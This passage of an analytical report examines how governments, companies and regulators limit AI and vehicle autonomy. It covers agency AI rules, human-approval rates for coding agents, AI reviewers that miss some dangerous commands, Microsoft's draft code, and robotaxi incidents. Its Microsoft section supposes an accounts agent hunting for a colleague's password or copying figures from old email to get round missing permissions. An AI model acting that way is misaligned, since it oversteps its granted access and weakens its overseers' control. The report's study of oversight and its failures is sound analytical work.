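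Even one state institution could do both. In March, Peking University's cyberspace office (2026) listed a lecture on OpenClaw and a session on how to use it among the month's events, alongside items on data security. A university can teach people about software without wanting it on its own administrative systems, such as payroll.

This also happens outside one-party states and outside governments. Kakao barred its staff from using OpenClaw at work. Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open-source AI OpenClaw* reports that the company later let outside developers connect the agent to its platform, which gives access to Kakao's calendar, maps and gift services. Kakao stood to gain if its customers used the agent, even though it stood to lose if its employees did.

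### Standing rules for government AI

Most government AI is not banned, so agencies need rules for using it. In the United States, the main rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. Its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to adopt AI faster but set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019, and the government last revised it in June 2025. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a set of guidelines on large AI models in government work, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission issued in October 2025.

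| | United States | Canada | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | AI that is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety | Systems that make or support administrative decisions about people or businesses | Large AI models in government departments |
| Role of people | Oversight suited to the use, trained operators, and human review and appeal where appropriate | A person makes the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels | Officials check what the model produces; the model only assists |
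| Exemptions and waivers | National security systems, intelligence agencies and small pilots; an agency's AI chief can waive requirements | National security systems and systems still in testing | No formal waiver procedure |

Canada has the firmest limit. An agency answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system at one of four levels based on how serious and lasting its effects could be. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must decide at the upper two, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. Singapore's regulator applies a similar test of irreversible consequences to AI agents.

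M-25-21 contains no such fixed point. Agencies must test a high-impact system before they use it, assess its likely effects, have someone outside the project review the assessment, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. They must also provide "suitable" human oversight, which may not require a person to approve each action. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm and would fail if it waited for a person.

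Agencies must presume that many uses of AI are high-impact, including robots that could seriously injure someone, medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, decisions on benefits and the hiring of federal staff. But an agency can conclude that a particular use doesn't meet the definition if an official documents the reasons. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must review each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

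The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. It kept the requirement for human oversight but dropped a provision that agencies should, where practicable, let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions in favour of a human. Administrations that disagree about most other AI policy therefore seem to accept some kind of human review, perhaps because agencies already had to hear appeals before they had AI. Aerdts makes a similar point about the Netherlands, where general administrative law governs official decisions whatever technology produces them, and government decisions that involve AI agents need meaningful human intervention.

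Some local rules in China also treat AI as an assistant to an official, who remains responsible. The Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 AI "digital employees" in early 2025 and required each to have a human guardian, though the title doesn't guarantee that the guardian checks the work.

### When does human review count?

In August 2026, the director of the American personnel office addressed that problem in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), which advised agencies on when AI in hiring is high-impact under M-25-21, then still the controlling text. If an official independently reads an applicant's file and justifies the decision from it, an AI summary generally isn't a "principal basis" for the decision, and the minimum safeguards don't apply. If officials in practice just accept the software's recommendation, the use is high-impact even though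 a person formally approved it.

This is a better test than a signature, but it gives agencies an awkward incentive, because they can avoid the safeguards by documenting that their own officials exercise independent judgment. Kupor also wants agencies to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. If 500 people apply for a post and an official needs ten minutes to read each file properly, the review takes about 83 hours. Spending one minute on each AI summary would take about eight hours, but it would no longer be independent review, so an agency is less likely to deserve the exemption the more time the software saves.

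There is little evidence of compliance. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum safeguards, and had to stop any high-impact use that lacked them. Most also publish yearly inventories of the AI they use, which is how reporters knew about NASA's chatbots. Outsiders can learn from an inventory what an agency uses, but not whether anyone reads its safeguard documentation.

Canadian agencies must publish their impact assessments. In 2024 a register compiled by Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, listed about 300 government uses of AI, while agencies had published fewer than two dozen assessments. Many of those uses make no decisions about people and so need no assessment, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some required assessments were missing. China publishes no comparable national inventory, so its guidelines are the hardest of the three to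 check.

### Do government terms reach private buyers?

Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes a companion memorandum, M-25-22, as instructions on how agencies should acquire AI. Contracts for high-impact systems must let the agency meet the safeguards in M-25-21, so a supplier may have to provide test access, documentation and monitoring data. Other terms protect the agency's data and its ability to change suppliers. The memorandum exempts national security systems and common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. The second exemption could become more important as software companies add agents to office programs.

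Some of these terms could spread to private buyers, because a supplier that has built an approval step or a tamper-proof log for a government customer can offer it to everyone at little extra cost. American cloud companies already advertise their federal security authorisations to private customers. But the buyer still has to provide the human part of oversight. A bank that buys the same agent as a federal agency gets the approval step without any duty to train the person who uses it.

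There is no good evidence yet that private buyers have adopted the terms of M-25-22, and in the OpenClaw episode private employers acted before governments did. Government limits are more likely to spread in China, where the state owns the largest banks and many of the largest industrial companies, so one set of notices reaches much of the economy. The draft guidelines of March 2026 also advised enterprises in general to keep a register of approved agents and scan their networks for unapproved ones.

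Suppliers can also sell a separate product to governments, so they can meet an agency's terms without changing what they sell to anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both launched versions of their models for American government customers in 2025.

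## Why do companies hold back autonomy that the law would allow?

German law lets a driver read a book in a traffic jam while a Level 3 car drives itself. Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the only companies selling such cars there, and in early 2026 both decided to leave the feature out of their updated flagship saloons, although no regulator had told them to. Some private employers also banned the AI agent OpenClaw before governments did. These companies apparently decided that the benefits of the extra autonomy didn't justify its drawbacks.

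### The operator's calculation

Compensation is only one of the costs an operator risks when it stops requiring human approval. A failure that a person would have caught can also lose it customers or a permit. In return, it saves wages and gets work done faster, because the machine no longer waits for an answer. Removing the person pays if

*G* > Δ*p* (*sH* + *K*).

Here *G* is the yearly gain from speed and saved labour, and Δ*p* is the increase in the yearly probability of a serious failure. *H* is the harm such a failure does to other people, *s* is the share of that harm the company has to pay for, and *K* is the company's own loss, including customers and permits.

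Suppose a retailer has an agent that issues refunds and pays clerks $200,000 a year to approve them. Without the clerks, the yearly chance of a serious failure, such as a leak of customers' bank details, rises from 1% to 3%. Such a leak would do $12 million of harm to customers. The retailer would pay $2 million of that and lose another $3 million in business. The added risk therefore costs the retailer an average of $100,000 a year (2% of $5 million), which is less than the clerks cost, so on financial grounds it should dismiss them.

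The manager who makes that decision may keep the clerks even though the company would be better off without them. Say she would get a bonus of 1% of the savings, or $2,000, for removing them, but would lose a job worth $300,000 to her if the agent then made a bad refund. If a clerk had approved the refund, she would keep the job. A 3% chance each year of losing $300,000 costs her $9,000 a year on average, which is more than the bonus.

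Managers hold back autonomy in state firms as well as private ones. A state manager usually keeps even less of any saving, and a visible failure can end a political career as well as a job. In 2018 China's Communist Party told its organisations to tolerate honest mistakes by officials who try new things, because too many officials were avoiding responsibility. State managers are also under pressure to use agents, because the State Council has set a target for adopting them. An approval step lets a manager report that the office uses agents and still name a person who checked the work.

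This argument about blame is hard to test, since a manager who keeps an approval step out of fear can always say it is prudent. But it implies that many approval steps will be weak. The retailer's manager, for example, is protected once a clerk signs, even if the clerk reads nothing.

### Carmakers step back from Level 3

Carmakers have explained their decisions publicly, so the retreat from Level 3 driving shows more directly what operators weigh.

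| Carmaker | Level 3 system | Decision | Reasons the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot: up to 95 km/h on German motorways, and 40 mph in California and Nevada | Left out of the updated S-Class; a faster version is planned | American rules that differ by state; value to customers |
| BMW | Personal Pilot L3: up to 60 km/h on German motorways | Left out of the updated 7 Series | Limited benefit to customers; lack of demand |
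| Stellantis | AutoDrive: up to 60 km/h, never put on sale | Shelved in 2025 | High cost; complex validation; limited consumer interest |

BMW's prices show why demand was weak. Its Level 3 option cost €6,000, while the replacement will probably cost about as much as the €1,450 package in BMW's iX3, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. The cheaper system, called Level 2+, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they have to keep watching the road. Level 3 buyers therefore paid roughly €4,550 more, mainly for the right to look away in slow traffic. Someone who spent 30 hours a year in suitable traffic jams and kept the car for five years would have paid about €30 extra per hour.

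The system was also expensive to build because it needed lidar (laser sensors), and it still didn't work at normal motorway speeds, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough for Level 3 to make money, but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged, according to S&P Global.

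Mercedes has paused Level 3, but WardsAuto reports that the company is working on a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and is testing a driverless S-Class in Abu Dhabi. Its new Level 2 system already has much of the hardware for Level 3, which would also need backup steering, braking and power because the car could no longer rely on an attentive driver if one of the main systems failed.

The law did play some part. Mercedes complained about having to certify Drive Pilot state by state in America. S&P Global explains that each country in Europe has to bring the United Nations rules for Level 3 into its own law, and only a few had done so. Approval for BMW's Level 2 system, by contrast, covers 60 countries. Germany is the clearest case of voluntary restraint, since Level 3 was legal there and both companies had already built it.

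### Was liability the real reason?

Analysts put more weight on liability than the carmakers do, and it is not among the reasons in the table. S&P Global calls liability the main difference between Level 2 and Level 3, because it falls on the driver at Level 2 and on the manufacturer at Level 3. TechInsights (2026) says companies outside China see Level 3 as a commercial "liability trap."

That silence proves little, because a carmaker would not want to advertise its fear of lawsuits. But S&P Global's account of the law is too simple for Germany, where the vehicle's keeper still compensates the victim. If liability were the only reason, Mercedes would probably not be developing a faster Level 3 system and a driverless taxi, which would both expose it to more claims. It seems more likely that liability was one of several costs, and that too few people wanted the feature for its revenue to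 cover them.

Chinese carmakers are continuing with Level 3 under limits about as tight as those that made the German systems hard to sell. TechInsights describes the Arcfox and Changan trials as tests that the government permits to prepare for Level 4, not as commercial launches. Both brands belong to state-owned groups. Transport companies ran the cars when the trials began, so the carmakers didn't have to persuade private buyers to pay extra. For these companies, the gain *G* in the formula includes test data and official favour, which a German carmaker could not expect from selling an unpopular option.

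A limit can also depend heavily on who pays for the machine. China and Germany both allow Level 3 driving in principle. Level 3 cars are on Chinese roads because the state wants to learn from them, but customers in Germany didn't buy them, so they are disappearing from showrooms there.

### How often do people let AI agents act alone?

AI agents are a better test of whether operators stay cautious, because users can change an agent's autonomy with a setting and developers can count how often they do.

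The most detailed early data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Part of the study covered Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, which at the time required users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

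Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still supervising, but by stepping in when something looked wrong instead of approving every step. That interpretation is reasonable for software, where a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but it would be less reassuring for an agent that sends payments.

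The study also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because complex tasks have too many steps to approve. Anthropic's own model made these classifications without information on whether a person checked the work later.

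By the summer, step-by-step approval looked much weaker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most requests are for routine commands, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

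The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

In August, Anthropic stopped making human approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. A second AI model now reviews the agent's actions instead, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in one experiment. Business teams that adopted this mode completed about 25% more code changes. Anthropic gave large corporate customers extra time to review the new default, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

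OpenAI has moved the same way. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that its coding agent, Codex, stops for human approval about 200 times less often when another agent reviews its actions, and that this mode accounts for most use of the Codex desktop app inside the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that nearly all of OpenAI's staff use Codex.

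Agents do so much work that asking a person to approve their actions one by one is impractical. 爱范儿's *你的Codex 可能只解锁了1%，大神让它一天肝71小时* (2026) reports that the heaviest Codex users run several agents in parallel and average more than 60 hours of agent time a day. If each agent asked for approval once a minute, such a user would receive 3,600 requests a day, and answering them at ten seconds each would take ten hours.

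Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, agrees that constant requests don't make people behave safely. But he notes that the replacement still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, much as employers did when they kept OpenClaw off office computers.

People are still involved, but they often come in later. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, research agents work overnight and people review the finished code in the morning. According to Anthropic's figures, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for individual actions, which suggests that people use more judgment when they have something substantial to judge.

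### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft proposed to make human control the overriding aim in training its models while Anthropic and OpenAI were reducing approval requests. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft that the company published on 14 September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the draft a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview cited in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026).

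Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Suppose an agent closing a company's monthly accounts finds that it has no permission to open one of the files. It could search for a colleague's password or copy the figures from an old email, but under the draft it should leave the accounts unfinished and tell someone.

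A rule like this costs Microsoft revenue, because customers pay for finished accounts. It has not yet been tested. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revised version near the end of the year, which would guide models from 2027. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) notes that the code applies only to Microsoft's in-house models. Some of Microsoft's products run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

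In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, makes a separate case for limits that don't depend on a model's training. He argues that companies should treat an AI model like a powerful employee, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control without being malicious. Companies already handle that risk by giving each employee an identity and limited access, and by logging what they do. Nadella wants the same for models, with the controls outside the model so that it cannot change them. He also wants an authorised person always to be able to stop the model in the middle of a task, but he doesn't ask for a person to approve every action.

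Much of this matches the Five Eyes agencies' advice on agents, probably because both draw on the same long-standing security practice.

Nadella argues that a company remains responsible for what AI does on its behalf, whatever assurances the model provider gives. That responsibility gives customers good reason to restrain their agents. His argument also serves the interests of Microsoft, which supplies models and sells the identity and security software that a worried customer would need.

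### Is self-interest enough?

Operators clearly do restrain machines for their own reasons, but there are two problems with relying on this.

People learn from their own experience, which is a poor guide to rare failures. If an agent causes a serious loss once in every 5,000 sessions, about 86% of users will reach their 750th session without having seen one. They will reasonably trust the agent by then, so one would expect the rise in unsupervised sessions that Anthropic measured whether or not that trust is justified. The same applies to a company, although a large one sees more failures and can learn faster than any single user.

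Greater trust is sometimes reasonable. If people catch as few dangerous commands as the testers did, removing their approval may sacrifice very little protection, and an automated reviewer may be safer. But the protection then comes from the reviewer, so a company that removes human approval without replacing it is only being less careful.

The other problem is harm to outsiders. The retailer in the earlier example gained $100,000 a year by dismissing its clerks because it counted only $2 million of the $12 million that a leak would cost its customers. If it counted the full amount, the added risk would come to 2% of $15 million, or $300,000 a year. The clerks cost only $200,000, so the company and its customers together would lose $100,000 a year. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

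The retreat from Level 3 has the same weakness. Mercedes, BMW and Stellantis gave reasons related to buyers, costs and regulation, but none related to the safety of other people on the road. BMW replaced a system that worked at up to 60 km/h with one that works at up to 130 km/h and relies on the driver to stay alert. The new system may turn out to be safer or more dangerous for other road users, but they were not the customers whose demand BMW was measuring.

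A manager's fear of blame can make up for some of this. The retailer's manager keeps the clerks to protect her job, which also protects customers if the clerks actually check the refunds. If her employer starts judging her by how much work the agent completes, she has much less reason to keep the clerks.

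## How do accidents and public anger lead to limits on robotaxis?

People who share a road with a robotaxi usually aren't its customers, so they can't restrain the company by refusing to buy rides, but they can complain to the government that issues the company's permits. In both Wuhan and San Francisco, robotaxis stopped in traffic, residents complained and officials later restricted the cars. It is hard to tell whether the officials acted because people were angry or because the cars had failed.

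### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, has its largest operating area in Wuhan, in central China. The first big dispute there, in the summer of 2024, was mainly about jobs. Apollo Go charged much less than ordinary taxis, and a local firm with 159 taxis petitioned the transport authorities to restrict the service, saying that four of the firm's cars had gone out of service since April. The petition spread on social media in July, as did pictures of an Apollo Go car that had hit a pedestrian. Baidu said the contact was slight and that the pedestrian had crossed against the light.

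The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a republished Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that regulators froze new approvals late that year "to calm public sentiment" and resumed them in early 2025. If so, fear for jobs was enough, without a serious accident, to stop the industry's growth for several months. But the freeze came months after the protests, and the story names no official who confirms the motive.

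### A hundred stalled cars

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on Wuhan's roads, some on elevated highways. The traffic police said that the probable cause was a system fault, that passengers had got out safely and that nobody was hurt.

Press accounts are less reassuring. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary written 100 days later, adds that several drivers rear-ended other vehicles because they couldn't avoid the stationary cars. One passenger who pressed the emergency button reached an agent within seconds, learned that help was on its way and let himself out. Another said the system kept cutting him off and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*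 (2026).

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed the next day that the whole Wuhan service had stopped taking orders. It is unclear whether Baidu or the city made that decision.

The national response is harder to document. Reuters reported that Chinese authorities held a meeting in April and ordered local governments to inspect their own road tests. The account of a permit freeze comes from the Bloomberg story, published on 29 April. Its sources said regulators had stopped issuing new Level 4 licences, so no company could add cars, start a test or enter another city. Reuters could not verify this, and the ministries did not respond to questions. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

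The evidence for the end of the freeze is slightly better. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (The Star, 2026), which again relies on Bloomberg and unnamed people, reports that an industry-wide review finished in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. On 21 July, the company Momenta announced that it had permission to test robotaxis in Shenzhen (Gasgoo, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*, 2026). Its statement is on the record, but it proves only that one city was approving tests in July, not that approvals had stopped in April. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) notes that the permit covers testing, not a commercial service without a safety driver, and that each city still had to make its own safety assessment.

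Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, after about four months. *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) describes a partial restart in outlying districts, away from the crowded centre. A city transport official had said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. By early September, however, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, so nobody outside the company and the government knows what it had to do to resume.

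### Cruise loses its permits

San Francisco's dispute also began with complaints. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, to reject a citywide expansion by Waymo. The authority cited emergency calls about robotaxis that had blocked traffic. But that August the commission let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, run paid services around the clock.

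Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the cars, could only suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, explains that the DMV instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

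On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of misrepresenting the crash, because Cruise had reportedly paused the video before it showed the dragging.

Cruise never regained permission to drive without a person in the car. General Motors withdrew its funding in 2024 and now uses the technology in driver assistance.

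### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The Assembly's paper reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

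At a hearing in March, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that police and other responders had to move robotaxis themselves. Gioino quotes her as saying that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

Waymo said its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm. During the outage, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Waiting for human approval contributed to the problem because the stopped cars blocked traffic behind them. Waymo paused its service, resumed it the next day and later updated the software to handle such outages better.

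The Wuhan failure may have been similar. The Chinese commentary blames a broken connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety routine that stopped each car where it was. Baidu has not confirmed this. The commentary also describes a draft of a mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June, under which a car that loses its connection must handle the situation itself and may not leave it to remote staff. The drafters probably began work before the stoppage, but the standard, like Waymo's fix, makes the car less dependent on a person, so accidents do not always lead to tighter human control.

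The DMV placed no restriction on Waymo after the power cut, even though Waymo's cars had caused far more stoppages than Baidu's. This was probably partly because the DMV still had only the same two drastic options as in 2023. Suspending Waymo's permit over one night without traffic lights would have removed every driverless taxi in the state. New rules of 28 April 2026 let the DMV reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area, or require a person in the car.

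### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the Los Angeles area in November 2025. The following spring, Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101, said his car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Police followed the car. Waymo stopped all its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June to change their software, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. The cars returned to the freeways in late July.

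On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on a highway near Burlingame. The next day, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while someone cleared debris, and a Waymo tried to get past them. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that officers had to block it with their patrol cars. A passenger in another car filmed this, and the video had more than 3.3 million views by 17 November.

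The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones despite the earlier fixes. Waymo said nobody was injured and nothing was hit, and its crash record is much better than that of human drivers. The danger was mainly to construction workers, who could not know whether an approaching car would stop.

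MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely. The DMV will then decide whether freeway rides can resume, and it has given no date. The order still allows Waymo to carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a trained person at the wheel. Waymo also took its driverless cars off freeways in other states, where the order does not apply.

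### How complaints reach regulators

San Francisco's residents can vote out their mayor, but state agencies license robotaxis, and there is no federal law on the safety of automated vehicles. The city therefore has to take its complaints to the state, where they eventually had an effect. In 2024, after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns, the Legislature passed a law that requires a dedicated emergency phone line and lets local officials order robotaxis out of an emergency area. Since July 2026, the DMV's rules have required companies to answer that line within 30 seconds. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that companies have two minutes to clear an area.

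The courts have been slower. San Francisco sued the utilities commission in December 2023 over Waymo's expansion, but the expansion went ahead. The woman dragged by the Cruise car reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, months after the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits.

Elections probably had little direct influence on the freeway ban. The governor appoints the DMV's director, but Californians had voted eight days before the order, and Governor Newsom could not run again.

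Journalists and passengers with phones seem to matter more, because they can inform regulators as well as make people angry. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV used to learn about stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news, because companies didn't have to report them. As companies begin to report these stoppages, publicity should become less important as a source of information, but not as a source of pressure.

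The taxi firm's petition went through a long-established Chinese system in which government offices take complaints from people and companies. Officials also watch social media for signs of unrest. A serious accident or large protest can hurt a local official's career, but Wuhan's officials also had a reason not to restrict Baidu, which brought the city investment and prestige. National ministries have less to lose from restricting a project in one city. This may be why the reported freeze came from Beijing, although nobody has shown that any official feared for his career over robotaxis.

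Surveys suggest that Americans were uneasy about robotaxis well before the freeway ban. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter safety rules, 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. In a University of California, Berkeley, survey, 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco trusted automated vehicles, as did 47% of other drivers and 72.5% of passengers in the vehicles. Riding in one may build trust, or people who already trust the cars may be more willing to ride in them.

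Comparable polling on driverless cars in China is scarce. A 2024 Ipsos survey about AI in general found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese respondents came from an online panel that is more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and probably included few taxi drivers. People whose jobs AI threatens can be furious about it even if most of the population likes it.

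### Was it anger or the failure?

Restrictions tend to follow incidents that are both dangerous and widely seen, so a single case can't separate the effect of the danger from the effect of the publicity. It helps to include dangerous incidents that few people saw, widely seen incidents that posed little danger, and incidents that led to no restriction.

| Episode | Complaints | Safety failure | Government restriction |
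|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, 2024 | Taxi drivers feared for their jobs | One minor collision | Reported freeze on new permits, months later |
| San Francisco, October 2023 | City officials had objected since January | Cruise car dragged a pedestrian | Driverless permits suspended after 22 days |
| Los Angeles, June 2025 | Protesters burned at least six Waymos | None | None; Waymo paused its downtown service |
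| San Francisco, December 2025 | Mayor and emergency department | 1,593 stops in a power cut | None |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Stranded passengers and other drivers | About 100 stalled cars | Reported national freeze on new permits within a month |
| California freeways, November 2026 | Viral video | Repeated entries into work zones | Freeway ban after six days |

In California, public anger alone did not lead to limits on robotaxis. The Los Angeles crowd was protesting against immigration raids, and some activists claimed that Waymo's cameras fed police surveillance, so the episode is weak evidence that people feared the cars' driving. Parking is a better example, because residents had plenty to complain about and the DMV still didn't restrict the cars. Maxwell cites figures showing that Waymo received more than 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026,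 with fines totaling $957,008. That is about $115 each, which a company of Waymo's size can treat as a running cost.

The most likely explanation for the freeway ban is that repeated failures in work zones caused it and a highway patrol video made it come a little sooner. The DMV based its finding of imminent hazard on the work zones, where the failures had begun in the spring, and not on the incident in the video. A television station shared the video on 10 November, and the DMV issued its order the next day but said nothing publicly about it until 17 November. An agency that wanted to calm an angry public would hardly have waited six days to tell it. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, did say that the highway patrol incident contributed to the decision, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

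The Chinese evidence is more mixed. If Bloomberg's sources are right, public feeling caused the 2024 freeze almost by itself, which would make China's government more responsive to anger than California's in this case. The 2026 freeze followed a real failure, and permits reportedly returned after a safety review, which is consistent with safety being the main concern. But the freeze also covered companies whose cars had not stalled. Officials may have suspected that other fleets had the same technical weakness, or they may have wanted to avoid a second embarrassing stoppage. Bloomberg reported that Beijing was also worried about public resentment of job losses from AI.

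China and California each acted after failures on their own roads, and neither seems to have needed the other's example. China reportedly stopped the whole industry from growing but left other companies' existing services alone. California removed one company from one type of road and published its reasons. The responses were alike only in that a visible failure led officials to reduce what robotaxis could do.

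### How long the restrictions lasted

Most of these restrictions were short. China's reported freeze lasted about three months, and Apollo Go was absent from Wuhan for about four. Waymo's first freeway pause, largely its own decision, lasted about two months.

The companies kept expanding in the meantime. In late July, while its Wuhan cars were still idle, Baidu's Apollo Go began road tests in London with partners including Lyft's European taxi platform, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). In October, three weeks before the freeway ban, Reuters reported that Waymo planned to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 within 14 months.

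Cruise is the exception, and its offence was failing to tell the truth about a crash. Engineers can fix software that drives into work zones and show a regulator the results, but it is much harder for a company to prove that it will be honest about its next crash. Cruise also depended on funding from its parent company, General Motors, which decided to stop providing it.

A short restriction can still be effective, since there is no reason to keep a car off the freeway once it drives safely there. But Waymo's cars had been back on the freeway for only about three months when they entered another work zone. The DMV has now asked for evidence that the fix works before it lets them return.

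## Why do medicine and the courts still require a human decision?

The Chinese Supreme People's Court's Opinions of December 2022 bar AI from replacing judges whatever level the technology reaches, so even software that judged better than any person could only assist. California, by contrast, may let Waymo's cars back on the freeway once the company shows that they can handle construction zones.

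One explanation for rules like this is that mistakes in medicine and law are severe and hard to reverse. If so, governments would keep dangerous decisions for humans and let machines make routine ones. Another is that the public can discipline a person who holds a licence or an appointment. Governments would then want a named person behind even trivial decisions, unless someone else could be held responsible. A less flattering explanation is that professions protect their work and income, in which case they would fight hardest for the work that pays and willingly give up the paperwork.

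| Rule | Date | Human role | Penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, online prescriptions | February 2022 | The doctor who sees the patient writes the prescription; AI may not generate it automatically | None of its own; ordinary discipline of doctors and clinics | Trial rules; Hunan province repeated the ban in 2025 |
| California, SB 1120 | Signed September 2024 | A physician or other qualified professional makes any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary | Administrative fines; a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime | In force since January 2025 |
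| Illinois, AI therapy | August 2025 | A licensed professional conducts therapy and approves any treatment plan that AI drafts | Up to $10,000 per violation | In force |
| Utah, prescription renewals | Signed October 2025 | A doctor approves each renewal at first, later checks afterwards, and finally checks a sample | The state can end the trial, which restores the licensing rules | Running in November, after the original 12 months |
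| China, courts | December 2022 | Judges make every ruling; AI output is for reference only | None of its own; judges' ordinary liability | In force |
| EU, judicial AI | 2024 | People oversee AI that helps judges research or apply the law, and the final decision stays human | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; member states decide whether public bodies can be fined | Duties postponed to December 2027 |
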